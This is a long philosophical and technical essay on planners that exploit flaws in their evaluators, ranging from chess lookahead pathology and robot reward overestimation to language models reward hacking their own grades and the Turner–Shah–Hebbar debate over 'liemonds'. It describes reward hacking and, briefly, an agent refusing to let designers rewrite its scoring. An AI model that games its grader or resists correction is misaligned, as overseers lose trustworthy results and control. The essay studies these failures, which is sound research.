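The program scores the position as if it had saved a bishop by giving up a pawn, when it will in fact lose both. On its next turn the bishop is still in danger, so the program gives up a rook for a lesser piece to delay the loss again. Programs of the time sometimes did this repeatedly for five or six moves and turned a winning position into a hopeless one.

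Unlike in the optimizer's curse with random noise, the program controls the order of the moves, so it can bring about the positions its evaluator misjudges. Even an evaluator that is accurate for nearly all positions gives little protection against this.

In 1983, Friedel used the effect against a commercial chess computer from a lost position. He made a pointless king move instead of taking a knight he could have captured. The machine then gave away its pawns one after another to postpone losing the knight, and he got a draw.

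Modern programs no longer make this mistake. Friedel let a current one play a similar position at a thousandth of a second per move, and it still won. Deeper search is part of the reason. When a chess program looks further ahead, it replaces guesses about a position with facts about what follows. An agent that only considers more plans has more chances to be wrong, without any better information about each plan.

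Even searching deeper doesn't always help. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, found an infinite class of games in which deeper search makes the choice of move more and more random. Nau (1983) reports that searching deeper consistently made decisions worse for a wide class of evaluators. The programs in these studies assume that each player will choose the move with the best score for that player. They therefore take the highest estimate at their own turns and the lowest at their opponent's, which selects an extreme estimate at every level of the search. In Nau's games, the harm from this selection outweighed the benefit of the extra depth.

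In real games, positions that are close together tend to have similar values, which makes the problem much rarer. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), reviewing this work in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, list that similarity as one of three factors in the problem, along with the number of moves available at each turn and the number of different scores the evaluator can give. *Pathology in Heuristic Search (2008)* reports that the problem disappears from a mathematical model of such games once the model treats the evaluator's errors appropriately. Still, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found situations where looking ahead makes decisions worse in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and a sliding-tile puzzle.

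When more search leads to worse decisions, the cause may be how the planner combines scores rather than exploitation of its evaluator. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied a newer method that rates each move by the average result of the lines explored after it. They proved that in some games this method can get worse with more search even if its evaluator is perfect. When set to explore very broadly, it averages over so many bad continuations that good and bad moves get similar ratings.

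### The most probable translation

A neural translation program gives every possible output a probability, its estimate of how likely that output is as a translation of the original. There are too many possible outputs to check them all, so the program usually builds its translation one word at a time and keeps only a few promising beginnings at each step. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) investigated what this shortcut missed by devising a search guaranteed to find the most probable output and running it on a standard English-to-German test set.

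Stahlberg and Byrne found that a translation model gave its highest score to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences they tested. Beam search, the usual approximate method, had hidden this by failing to find the empty outputs. These outputs are errors because they are not correct translations, and judging that requires no theory of value. Stahlberg and Byrne traced the fault to a bias towards short outputs and showed that requiring a minimum length removed the empty translations.

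The result is now mainly of historical interest, but it leaves some doubt about what was wrong. A long sentence has many acceptable translations, which share the probability between them. An empty output could have a probability of one in ten thousand and still be more probable than any of them. So the scores may not have been far off as probabilities, even though picking the highest was a terrible way to translate. An agent can take a decent estimate of one thing and use it as an estimate of another.

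### Robots that search against learned scores

Robot planners closely resemble the planner described at the start, and many use an evaluator learned from experience. In simulation, researchers can compare the evaluator's scores with what the robot achieves.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, tested the estimates of a system called TD-MPC2, which plans a few steps ahead and adds a learned estimate of the reward that will follow. That estimate is meant to match the reward earned by the system's basic policy, which chooses actions without the planner. They compared it with the reward the policy actually earned, averaged over 100 episodes. The estimate was 15% too high for a one-legged robot learning to stand and 231% too high for a trotting dog. For a humanoid with 61 controls, it was 746% too high in one task and 2,159% too high in another.

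One proposed explanation for these errors is a mismatch between the planner and the policy. The planner collects the experience that the system learns from, and it steers the robot away from many situations that the policy would get into. If the evaluator overrates one of those situations, the error can go uncorrected because the robot never goes there.

Planning systems don't always overestimate. *Dream-MPC (2026)* tested TD-MPC2's estimates for a running dog on a stronger policy from another system and found them too low. This is partly expected, because the estimates describe what TD-MPC2's own weaker policy would earn. The errors were smaller when TD-MPC2 had trained with its planner than without it.

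Inflated scores also don't necessarily lead to bad choices. If an evaluator overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Finding out whether search does harm requires varying how hard the planner searches and comparing the results.

Bakshi and Bose built a planner that starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations, generates 256 variations on its intended movements and scores them with a network trained on comparisons between pairs of clips. A setting controls how strongly the planner favours the top-scoring variations. The planner predicts the results with the true simulator, so its forecasts are right and any failure comes from the scoring. Bakshi and Bose measure the scoring errors against the simulator's measure of success and facts such as whether a drawer is open.

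The imitating policy alone opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs. With a scorer trained on one person's 300 comparisons, gentle search opened it in 20 of 20 runs and hard search in 0 of 20. Hard search cut the true return from the policy's 898 to 216, a 76% drop. With a perfect scorer, the same hard search raised the return to 1,090, so the search method didn't cause the drop.

When the person expressed a preference, it agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time. The trouble seems to have come from 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose left those pairs out and put all the others in their true order, hard search never opened the drawer. When they left out 55 random pairs instead, it opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The planner was choosing among movements that differed only slightly, so it needed the close comparisons that the person couldn't make.

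Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal this. Another drawer scorer, trained on 500 artificial comparisons, ranked 88% of unseen pairs correctly, but on the movements the planner was considering, the correlation between its scores and the true returns was only 0.07.

Search sometimes helps in these experiments. When the scorer had learned from 2,000 comparisons instead of 500, hard search improved performance on the drawer task, though it still ruined performance on a plate-sliding task. In a window-opening task, it helped no matter how few comparisons the scorer had learned from. Most of the figures are based on only ten runs, and all come from simulations.

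Bakshi and Bose also examined how the learned scorer rated the robot's actual behavior. In the drawer task with artificial comparisons, harder search raised that rating while the true return fell, because the robot had lifted its hand into a corner that the scorer overrated. With human comparisons, harder search lowered the rating. The planner kept pursuing movements that looked good in advance but no longer did once it planned again. This second result would count as a failure even if a high rating were the terminal goal.

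*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction errors instead. The robot runs on a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The model proposes up to 75 short movements, a simulator predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted progress and safety. The researchers added faults to the simulator, such as errors of about 10 centimetres in the predicted final positions of objects, and judged each choice with an accurate simulator.

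Across 60 tasks and three kinds of fault, going from 1 proposal to 75 raised the share of runs that the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator, the share rose to 49.8%, so search with the faults still helped overall, but about half as much. Some tasks went much worse. When the robot had to hand over a soda, success fell from 50% with 5 proposals to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose that task because it shows the effect, and the percentages come from ten runs for each number of proposals.

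Their count of hidden dangers is better evidence for how the selection works. They took a fixed set of recorded situations and had the system choose only among movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. The system chose a movement that was actually unsafe 95 times when given the first 5 proposals in each situation, and 161 times when given all 75. The situations and the simulator's faults were the same in both cases, but with more proposals the system had more opportunities to find a dangerous movement that looked safe.

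### Language models that judge their own work

A language model can write an answer, grade it and use the grade to improve. Because the same model does both, it has the same blind spots in each role, and a bad reason that led it to write an answer may well lead it to grade that answer highly.

Pan, He and colleagues (*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, 2024) had a language model revise essays over several rounds, using ratings and comments from the same underlying model. The ratings diverged from those of human judges, even though nobody had trained the model to fool its grader. The models are now old, and human opinion of an essay is a less definite standard than checkmate in chess.

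Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a problem can have a known answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths problems without showing it the answers. The model tried each problem many times and was rewarded for answers that matched its own most common one. This worked surprisingly well at first, and the model soon did about as well as models trained with the correct answers, presumably because its most common answer was usually right.

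But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also agrees with itself and earns the full reward, and the training came to favour such answers. The reward can therefore stay high while accuracy falls. The researchers could detect this because they had the correct answers, which the model lacked.

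## Terminal evaluators and the case that nothing has failed

With games, translations and robots, researchers could compare an evaluator's scores with a result that didn't depend on them. A terminal evaluator allows no such comparison because its scores aren't estimates of anything else, such as carbon or checkmate. Even an absurdly high score therefore can't be an overestimate. If the look-alike agent's evaluator is terminal, the warehouse seems to be a success.

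### Liemonds and counterfeit money

A 2023 online discussion, *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?*, contains a good defence of that conclusion. A property is adversarially robust if it holds even when something is trying to break it. The person who opened the discussion could see why a public chatbot needs this, since some users try to make it misbehave, but not what would attack a system from the inside. A critic of Turner's view answered that the agent's own planner would. The planner searches for plans that the evaluator scores highly, and some of those plans score highly for reasons the designers never intended.

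The critic's example was the "liemond", which, like the look-alikes in the warehouse, scores as well as a diamond but is much easier to get in bulk. The critic pointed out that plans to make liemonds are "only adversarial from the perspective of the humans who trained the agent", who would say it had found a hole in its evaluator. The critic took the same view of the agent that prints counterfeit money.

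One reason to find this persuasive is that no further information would change the agent's mind. People usually call a choice a mistake when the person who made it would take it back after learning some fact. An agent with a terminal evaluator could learn that its designers wanted carbon, and that it values liemonds only because none turned up in its training, but neither fact would give it a reason to score them lower.

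The other main participant, who defended Turner's view, had asked why an agent trained on diamonds would ever think of making liemonds. The critic answered with a human example, asking why anyone would think of saving lives by uploading minds to a computer, when all their good feelings about saving lives came from people with bodies and genes. Uploading is a bizarre hack by the standard of natural selection, but a thoughtful person can arrive at it by taking their own values seriously.

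The example of the frozen heads depends on an assumption about the person's values. Someone might help freeze a thousand heads, then become convinced that an upload is only a copy and that all thousand people are dead. That person would regret the plan by their own standards. The critic avoids this by supposing that uploaded people count as alive under the person's values. The liemond story needs a similar assumption. Liemonds may be a mistake if the agent's idea of a diamond refers to a real kind of stone, which the agent could be wrong about, but not if the idea covers anything that gets the score.

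### Do agents aim at diamonds or at scores?

The defender replied that agents aim at diamonds, not at scores. In this view, a learned value function forecasts reward, and the agent need not make a high forecast its goal. Its planner works on whatever goal the agent sets, such as finding a route to a bar or getting a promotion. The planner would search for high scores only if the agent set that as the goal, and training on diamonds gives the agent no reason to do so.

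The defender also described how such an agent would learn. At first it may not know that liemonds exist, and it would readily accept one. But when it sets out to get diamonds, it reads about them, visits jewellers or studies how they form. These steps lead to diamonds rather than liemonds, which come from a different process. Each real diamond strengthens the habits that led to it, so the agent gets better at finding real ones. It won't produce liemonds by accident while trying to make diamonds.

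The critic thought this underestimated the agent. Limiting what it can think about might reduce the number of liemond plans from, say, a thousand to five, but a good planner is good at finding rare plans. The critic also expected the evaluator's faults to shape the planner during training. If the evaluator overrates blue diamonds, training will most strongly reinforce the actions that lead to blue ones. An intelligent agent that later notices a bucket of blue paint might start painting its diamonds. The defender answered that a planner learns only from situations it has encountered. An agent that never printed money in training never got a high score for it, so training hasn't reinforced printing money.

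They did agree that one type of agent optimizes its value function. This agent uses a world model to predict the results of its actions, explores many sequences of actions with a tree search, and takes the action with the highest expected score. The defender added only that it would also need some way of proposing actions.

The critic then described an agent that chooses among whole futures, or histories. It picks a history h with probability

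P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) / Σ exp(U(h′)/T)

The sum covers all possible histories, and a smaller T makes the choice less random. If T is 1, a history with 40 liemonds is e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times as likely to be chosen as one with 10 diamonds. The defender agreed that this agent would need an evaluator without exploitable flaws, but thought this was a foolish way to plan. The defender said a sensible agent would choose among futures similar to those that had worked out well before, and compared this to taking 10,000 pictures from a program that generates faces and keeping the five that a face detector rates highest. Those five would almost certainly be faces, even if some meaningless pattern could get a far higher rating. The critic accepted this prediction, but noted that 10,000 pictures is not a very large search.

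Most of this concerns how often agents will make liemonds. It bears less on whether making them is an error, because an agent can aim at diamonds and still have an idea of diamonds that includes liemonds. Another commenter on Turner's essays similarly argued that the programmer and the AI may understand diamonds differently, so what the programmer sees as an exploit may be, for the AI, an excellent new way to make diamonds. The defender's agent would look up the word "diamond" and correct its idea, so it treats that idea as something that could be wrong about the world. This means it has an estimating evaluator, so the reply doesn't apply to an agent with a terminal one.

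### Shah's argument

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah told Turner's defender that an agent can think its evaluator is wrong only if it has a separate way of judging it. Without one, all the agent's judgments about better and worse come from the evaluator, so it has nothing to compare the scores with. Shah calls speaking of mistakes in such an agent's evaluator a "type error", a programming term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as taking the square root of a name. We could measure the mistakes against what the designers wanted, but then we would no longer be talking about the agent alone.

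The purest example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable process that might be producing its observations and rewards, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it in full. Nothing in AIXI evaluates whether reward is worth having, so it can't discover that it was pursuing the wrong thing.

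Shah makes the same point about Bill, the man who wants only to believe that he has diamonds. Bill comes from a quiz in which Turner asks readers which of two men is a grader-optimizer. The other man finds his workshop broken into and his diamonds gone. He considers calling the police, and limits how long he thinks because delay would make him less likely to recover them. Shah asks who said that the point was for Bill to have diamonds. One can call Bill's wish an error only by appealing to that goal, which he doesn't have.

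Shah thinks an agent that can judge its own evaluator will guard against errors, whether it is a grader-optimizer or has values of its own. He imagines an AI that values diamonds and finds a cheaper way to make them that leaves some impurities. It runs so many factories that even a 0.001% saving matters, but it isn't sure how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond, so it has to work out what it means by "diamond". Turner's defender replied that this AI would be trying to avoid errors, and might not use the new process until it had found a way to stop itself from lowering its standard of purity later. Shah agreed, but said that a grader-optimizer able to reflect on its grader would be just as careful.

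Shah's argument seems right about what an agent can notice, but it doesn't follow that there is nothing to notice. A watch, to borrow an object the philosopher David Enoch uses in discussing values, can be slow relative to the correct time even if no part of it can detect the error. Shah's conclusion therefore depends on there being no similar standard that a terminal evaluator could fall short of. He raises this point by asking where the "true" grader would be, a fair challenge that someone might be able to answer.

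### The gap between people and machines

Shah also claims that the difference between Turner's two designs matters much less once we consider the people as well as the machine. If people build a grader-optimizer, they try to make a grader that the agent can't fool, while the agent searches for plans that fool it. If they build an agent with its own values, they try to give it the right ones, while the agent searches for plans that do well by the values it actually got. Either way, the agent may find plans that score highly but people would hate. Shah considers this an ordinary principal-agent problem, the economist's term for the difficulty of getting someone else to act in your interest. He doesn't think any design avoids it.

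He gives examples of how the values could go wrong. In one, an AI in training makes pictures of diamonds, and its trainers reward it because they think the diamonds are real, so it comes to value pictures. In another, they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, which leads it to diamonds at the time, but much later it fills the universe with clear quartz.

Turner replied that values don't have to be perfect. He imagined two diamond fanatics, one who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white, and expected that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent. An agent that wanted only high evaluations of its diamond plans would not make them. Shah answered that a slightly weakened value may do little harm, but that an agent will use all its abilities to pursue a wrong value, such as the one for pictures.

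Turner's defender argued that grader-optimizers need more to go right. Their designers must build both a grader that can't be fooled and an agent that wants the grader's approval, while the other design needs only an agent that makes its decisions for the sake of diamonds. Shah answered that trainers can't instil that value unless they can judge the agent's plans accurately, since otherwise they will reward the wrong ones, and that trainers who can judge plans accurately already have a grader that is hard to fool. He admitted that the argument was loose, because instilling values might require a solution that works 80% of the time, while a grader-optimizer might need one that works more than 99% of the time. The defender still thought instilling values was more promising, but agreed that this wasn't obvious.

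Whichever of them is right, they describe failures to give people what they wanted. Filling the universe with quartz would be a catastrophe, but Shah's story gives no sign that the AI has misjudged its own values.

### Standards that nobody can violate

If a terminal evaluator can't be wrong, it may not set a standard at all. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation occurs. The writer's only way to check whether today's sensation is the same as last week's is whether it seems the same. Wittgenstein concludes that if whatever seems right is right, we can't talk about "right" here.

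Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, makes a related argument about practical reason, against the view that people who are thinking clearly always want whatever will satisfy their desires most overall. On this view, people who act against their own interests must have miscalculated. Korsgaard compares them to a woman who mixes a martini with white vinegar because she thinks it is vodka. The woman has made a factual mistake, but there is nothing wrong with her will, and what she does makes sense given what she believes. If every failure were like hers, nobody could violate the principle of pursuing their own interests. The principle would then only describe how people behave, and couldn't be a standard for how they ought to behave.

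The principle "choose the plan that your evaluator scores highest" looks like a description of this kind when we apply it to the look-alike agent, which can't do anything else. That is awkward for people who think the agent has failed. It is also awkward for those who think it has done well, since there seems to be little point in praising an agent that could not have done badly.

This worry is only partly justified. The agent can't break its own scoring rule, but its results can still score badly by that rule, as when the empty mine scored 0 and the agent had expected 50. Wittgenstein remarks that one can't say of the standard metre in Paris either that it is a metre long or that it isn't, because people use it to measure everything else. A terminal evaluator has a similar role, so it may make no sense to ask how well its scoring rule does by its own standard.

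Unlike the look-alike agent, people can also act against their own evaluations. Someone who rates staying sober above drinking but drinks anyway has violated a standard they accept. The choice claim is false of that person, so their failure is not puzzling.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a standard violable. In *The Error Condition*, Fix discusses Douglas Lavin's objection to Korsgaard that requiring every agent to be capable of error would rule out a perfectly rational agent. Lavin prefers a weaker condition, that a principle binds an agent as long as some kind of action would violate it, even if the agent could never perform that action. The look-alike agent's principle meets this condition because buying a thousand diamonds instead of a million look-alikes would violate it, even though the agent will never do so.

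Fix rejects both versions because they treat making an error as something that an agent has the capacity to do. In Fix's view, an error is a capacity exercised badly, and what counts as badly depends on the capacity. For example, 54 is the right answer for someone adding 36 and 18, but the wrong one for someone dividing 36 by 18. By this reasoning, an evaluator with the capacity to count diamonds makes an error when it counts its first liemond, while one with the capacity to count sparkling stones does not. But it is hard to say which capacity the agent has.

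Philosophers also dispute whether an agent with only a terminal evaluator is under any rational requirement. Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* argues that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless there are also principles telling us which ends to adopt. Wallace (2001) argues that the requirement holds even for people who don't regard their ends as good. Wallace's position suits the liemond agent better, since it lets us fault the agent for bungling the production of liemonds without faulting it for wanting them.

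### Reading the rule from the scores

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) shows why it is hard to say which capacity an agent has. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every earlier sum the person has done fits both functions.

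Kripke argues that a person's disposition to answer 125 doesn't establish that they meant addition, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If dispositions settled which function someone meant, nobody could ever add wrongly. A person who regularly forgot to carry would be correctly computing a different function. The same problem affects machines, because a wire can melt or a gear can slip. To call the resulting output a malfunction, we need to know what the machine was supposed to compute, and we can't determine that from its outputs alone.

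An evaluator that gives one point for each diamond and one for each liemond might be counting both kinds of stone perfectly or counting diamonds badly, and its scores would be the same either way. Anyone who infers the rule from the scores has ruled out error in advance, because the scores will always fit that rule. So the value claim needs more support than a list of the evaluator's outputs. But the outputs don't show that the evaluator is counting diamonds badly either, so Kripke's argument doesn't support the claim that the agent has failed.

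One could choose the simplest rule that fits nearly all the scores and treat the exceptions as errors. This works fairly well for a rare glitch, such as a plan whose wording makes the evaluator return 5,000. It works badly for liemonds, because the evaluator scores them consistently, and "one point per sparkling stone" is at least as simple as "one point per diamond".

### What a terminal evaluator can still get wrong

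Even if we know the rule and the agent cares about nothing else, the agent can still make a wrong forecast. Its scoring machinery can also depart from the rule, for example when a plan's wording makes the machinery malfunction.

An agent can also misunderstand what it would take to satisfy the rule. As a boy, Bill would imagine going to school and also having tons of diamonds, and he briefly tricked himself into thinking he had found a plan for getting them. If he wants a belief that lasts, such tricks fail by his own standard.

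These are all factual mistakes or malfunctions, and the liemond agent's case involves neither. The agent knows what the stones are, and its evaluator applies the rule correctly. To find fault with the rule itself, we need a standard other than the scores and the agent's satisfaction with them. One candidate is the job the evaluator exists to do.

### Frogs, beetles and the function of a detector

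Biologists can say that a heart or a kidney is malfunctioning without assuming that it evaluates its own performance. Many philosophers explain this through natural selection. They define a trait's function as the effect that explains why selection favoured earlier traits of the same type. On this account, kidneys have the function of filtering waste from the blood because doing so kept them in the population. A kidney that doesn't filter waste is malfunctioning, even if it never has.

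This would answer Kripke's question about what a device is supposed to compute, and it would allow an evaluator to be wrong even if it had no way to notice. Some philosophers use it to explain how a mental state can misrepresent the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that these theories treat the "norms" of functions as descriptive. Such norms describe what selection favoured, not what anyone ought to do.

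The standard example is the frog. Cells in its eye respond to small, dark, moving things, and the frog snaps at whatever sets them off. In a pond this is usually a fly, but in a laboratory it can be a lead pellet, which the frog will swallow just as readily. Snapping at pellets doesn't feed the frog, so something has gone wrong relative to the function of the whole system.

The behavior of Australian jewel beetles looks more like a search for high scores. Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that males of one species were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's wing covers do, and they were far bigger than any female. The males stayed on the bottles, where ants attacked at least one of them. Their way of choosing a mate had presumably worked well until something in the environment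 displayed the same signs more strongly than a beetle could.

The frog's exact mistake is harder to identify. If its detector represents food, it misrepresents the pellet, but if it represents small, dark, moving things, it is right about the pellet, which just isn't edible. Selection doesn't obviously favour either answer, because small, dark, moving things were usually food in the ponds where frogs evolved. Jerry Fodor pressed this objection in 1990. PhilPapers' *Teleological Accounts of Mental Content* describes the failure to assign definite functions, and so definite contents, as the main objection to theories of this kind.

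Ruth Millikan's solution is to look at what the rest of the frog needs from the signal to function, which suggests that the signal represents food. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, describes Karen Neander's view that a simple perceptual state represents whatever it has the function of being caused by. This suggests that the frog's detector represents the object's look and movement, so it is not mistaken about the pellet. Collier contrasts this view with theories on which the state represents whatever it has the function of varying with, which can assign it a different content. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempted solutions and considers some of the most important unanswered objections.

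The liemond agent raises the same difficulty. If its training included diamonds but no liemonds, rewarding it for diamonds was no different in practice from rewarding it for sparkling, hard stones. Its training history therefore doesn't establish whether its evaluator's function is to count diamonds or to count sparkling, hard stones. If the trainers had included some liemonds and withheld the reward for them, we would have a much better case that the evaluator's function was to count diamonds, and that it was malfunctioning if it still gave points for liemonds.

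Even a clear malfunction would not show that the agent had failed by its own standards. Hardly anyone who uses contraception thinks they have failed because the sexual appetite has the function of producing offspring. It is also odd to let an agent's history decide whether it has failed. Imagine an exact duplicate of the liemond agent that came together by chance. It has no history of selection, so its evaluator has no function and can't malfunction, even though the duplicate would fill the same warehouse and be just as pleased with it.

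## Idealized values as what the evaluator estimates

One possible standard for judging the agent is its evaluator's function, which depends on the evaluator's past. Another is the agent's *idealized values*, or what it would value after learning and thinking more. Unlike its designers' wishes, these values are the agent's own. They can also differ from the agent's current scores, so it might fail by its own standards even when its forecasts are right.

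### Hebbar's proposal

The alignment researcher Vivek Hebbar suggested this in a discussion of Turner's work. Another commenter had noted that searching more widely made them more likely to find both an unusually good plan and one that fooled them. They could adjust how widely they searched, or improve how they evaluated plans so that wide searches became safer. Hebbar asked what "improve" was relative to and offered an answer.

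In his framework, the agent's allegiance is to an idealized utility function, U_ideal, and its evaluator, Eval, is a rough attempt to approximate it. His example of a U_ideal is *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished they were. The evaluator's error on a plan p is then

Eval(p) − U_ideal(p)

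Suppose the diamond agent would care only about carbon after learning some chemistry and thinking it over. Eval gives the warehouse of look-alikes 1,000,000, but U_ideal gives it 0. Both give 1,000 to the plan of buying a thousand diamonds. The agent has chosen a plan worth 0 over one worth 1,000, and the feature that raised its score, sparkle without carbon, added no value by the agent's own standard. Hebbar avoids the original puzzle by giving up the claim that the scores determine what the agent values.

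For Hebbar's agent, improving the evaluator means bringing it closer to U_ideal, and the agent will replace Eval with a new evaluator if it believes the new one is closer. The agent in the earlier example, which refused to let its designers rewrite its scoring, treated its current function as final. Hebbar's agent can also predict that a very wide search with Eval would turn out badly.

The framework explains what it would mean for the warehouse to be a mistake, but doesn't show that it was one. If the agent would still value sparkle no matter how much chemistry it learned or how long it reflected, U_ideal also gives the look-alikes the maximum score.

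### Estimating something you can't specify

The commenter found the idea tempting but didn't know what their own U_ideal was, and asked what it could mean to approximate it.

An evaluator doesn't seem to need a definition of U_ideal to estimate it. People judged which of two baths was hotter long before anyone could define temperature, though they were sometimes wrong. They could do this because a bath's temperature affects how it feels on the skin. It's less clear what connects a person's present opinions to U_ideal. Those opinions aren't caused by what the person would value after a thousand years of reflection and, if anything, help determine it.

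The commenter also asked what they had been doing before they first read about CEV on a blog. They already had ways of improving their judgment, such as looking for patterns in their own and other people's mistakes, working through ethical dilemmas and talking to selected people. Hebbar could answer that his framework describes what they were doing, whether or not they had a name for it.

A harder problem is that the commenter could decide CEV is a bad idea and drop it. If CEV defines what they are trying to approximate, what would they be judging it against? Perhaps they were always committed to something deeper, which CEV described badly. In that case, "U_ideal" is a placeholder for a standard that nobody has yet described.

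Another reader asked Hebbar whether he thought his changes to his own evaluator had moved him towards his U_ideal. Anyone would find this hard to answer without relying on their current evaluator. The reader preferred to point to things they had done and later regretted, which doesn't require a U_ideal.

### Shards all the way down

Turner liked Hebbar's proposal as a description of someone who cares about their family and knows that they will misjudge some plans. He objected to it as an account of how people work, though he wasn't sure Hebbar meant it as one. In Turner's view, all of a person's caring comes from their shards, and they don't have a sophisticated utility function in addition to a collection of crude tendencies.

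In Turner's candy example, one of the many small tendencies makes a person salivate on hearing the word "candy". If someone deleted that tendency, the person would still value candy in the normal way. Turner sees no reason to call the remaining tendencies an imperfect copy of some perfect candy value.

Turner can still make sense of a value that a person would be better off without. He describes a kind, altruistic man who becomes abusive whenever he enters one particular holiday home with his wife. If the man knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house and try to get rid of the tendency. He can condemn his behavior there on the basis of his other values, without appealing to a U_ideal.

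This example makes Turner's view more plausible, but it leaves open why the man's anger should be judged by the standard of his kindness. His kindness controls far more of his life, which explains why he will probably avoid the house but doesn't by itself explain why the anger is the mistake.

Hebbar could reply that U_ideal may just describe where the man's shards would lead him if he reflected for long enough, and was never supposed to be an extra part of his brain. Shah assumes something similar when he says that a careful, reflective agent with enough power would bring about roughly what its CEV would, because in some sense it is trying to. On this reading of U_ideal, Turner and Hebbar could agree about what is in the man's head and still disagree about whether the end point of his reflection has any authority over him now.

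### Why charge the battery?

Philosophers have a parallel dispute about what is good for people. Subjectivists about well-being hold that something is good for a person because the person wants it. Most add that only the wants the person would have if they were better informed count. In 2005, David Enoch asked what justifies subjectivists in adding this condition.

In Enoch's example, someone who wants to know the time has a reason to keep their watch's battery charged, because the watch might otherwise show the wrong time. But if the watch's reading *made* it that time, any reading would be correct, even with a dying battery, and this reason for charging it would disappear. Subjectivists think that desires make things good in much the same way, so Enoch asks why they should improve the desires first.

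A terminal evaluator is like the second watch. Hebbar treats the evaluator as the first kind of watch and U_ideal as the correct time. But U_ideal is also defined by the agent's responses, the ones it would have after some improvement. Enoch's question therefore applies to Hebbar too. If the agent's responses settle what it values, why use the improved responses instead of the ones it has?

One reason to idealize is that it gives more believable results. A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. A theory based only on her actual desires implies that the marriage would be good for her. Enoch accepts that idealizing avoids such results, but he considers it ad hoc to adjust a theory to give the right answers without an independent reason.

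Another answer appeals to ordinary practice. People who aren't sure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their desires more afterwards. Enoch thinks this practice makes most sense if people believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are tracking facts about value that don't depend on them. He makes an exception for subjectivists who admit that they are revising the ordinary idea of value. Many prominent subjectivists say they are doing this, so the exception is large.

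### A careful ice-cream tasting

Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) offers a reason for idealizing that Enoch had not considered. Sobel imagines a careful test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have the person cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure the person is equally hungry for each one, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They could also run the test double-blind so that nobody can steer it towards a preferred answer.

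These precautions do track what each flavour is like to eat, which is independent of the taster's preferences. They don't assume that there is already a correct favourite. Sobel says that subjectivists idealize for the same reason, because they want the person to have what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of each option.

Sobel connects this to what it means to want something. A woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she imagines, not the one she would get. If she would lose the desire on learning what the marriage would be like, then in a sense she never really wanted it. A desire that survives accurate information is more truly a desire for its object, so Sobel thinks subjectivists have a principled reason to give it special authority.

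Sobel also rejects the idea that subjectivists should start from actual desires. Enoch had argued that they should, because subjectivists want a person's good to suit that person as they are. Sobel replies that people don't usually feel alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. For example, visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to avoid asking in case the answer gave them a desire that felt alien.

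In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch maintained that the problem remained, and again pointed out that such theories privilege some of a person's responses over others. In his original article, he had similarly challenged philosophers who give special weight to intrinsic desires, or to desires that people strongly identify with, to explain why those desires should count when others don't. One can also ask Sobel why fitting its object better gives an informed desire authority over what is good for the person.

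Sobel's answer seems to me good enough for cases of ignorance. Someone who wants a thing because they are mistaken about it has a reason, from their own point of view, to go by what they would want if they knew the truth about it.

### Does this cover errors of scoring?

Sobel says explicitly that his procedure brings into focus non-normative facts about what the options would be like. His reply is therefore a good defence of correcting forecasts, but a much weaker one of correcting scores.

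Suppose someone has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but would love it. They know what a pineapple is and can correctly predict that they will be eating one. They have scored a correct forecast too low, unless a forecast includes what the fruit will taste like, in which case theirs was incomplete. Sobel discusses the suggestion that the ice-cream taster was looking for enjoyment all along, and that tasting only reveals which flavour provides it. This would make such cases simpler still, because the taster's mistake would be an ordinary prediction error about the means to a fixed end.

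So his reply covers some errors that would look like scoring errors in a planner whose world model produces bare descriptions. But once a person has tasted everything under ideal conditions, his argument gives no grounds for saying that they prefer the wrong flavour. The look-alike agent is in the same position. It knows the chemistry of its stones, and we can let it examine them for as long as it likes. If it still gives each one the highest score, it desires look-alikes as they are.

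People usually expect more from idealizing than this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists cases in which someone's evaluations seem open to correction, and five of them show how much Sobel's reply leaves out.

| Case | What would change the person's mind | Would an accurate grasp of the option be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A man wants his puppy to be happy, but it is really an unconscious robot | Learning what the "puppy" is | Yes |
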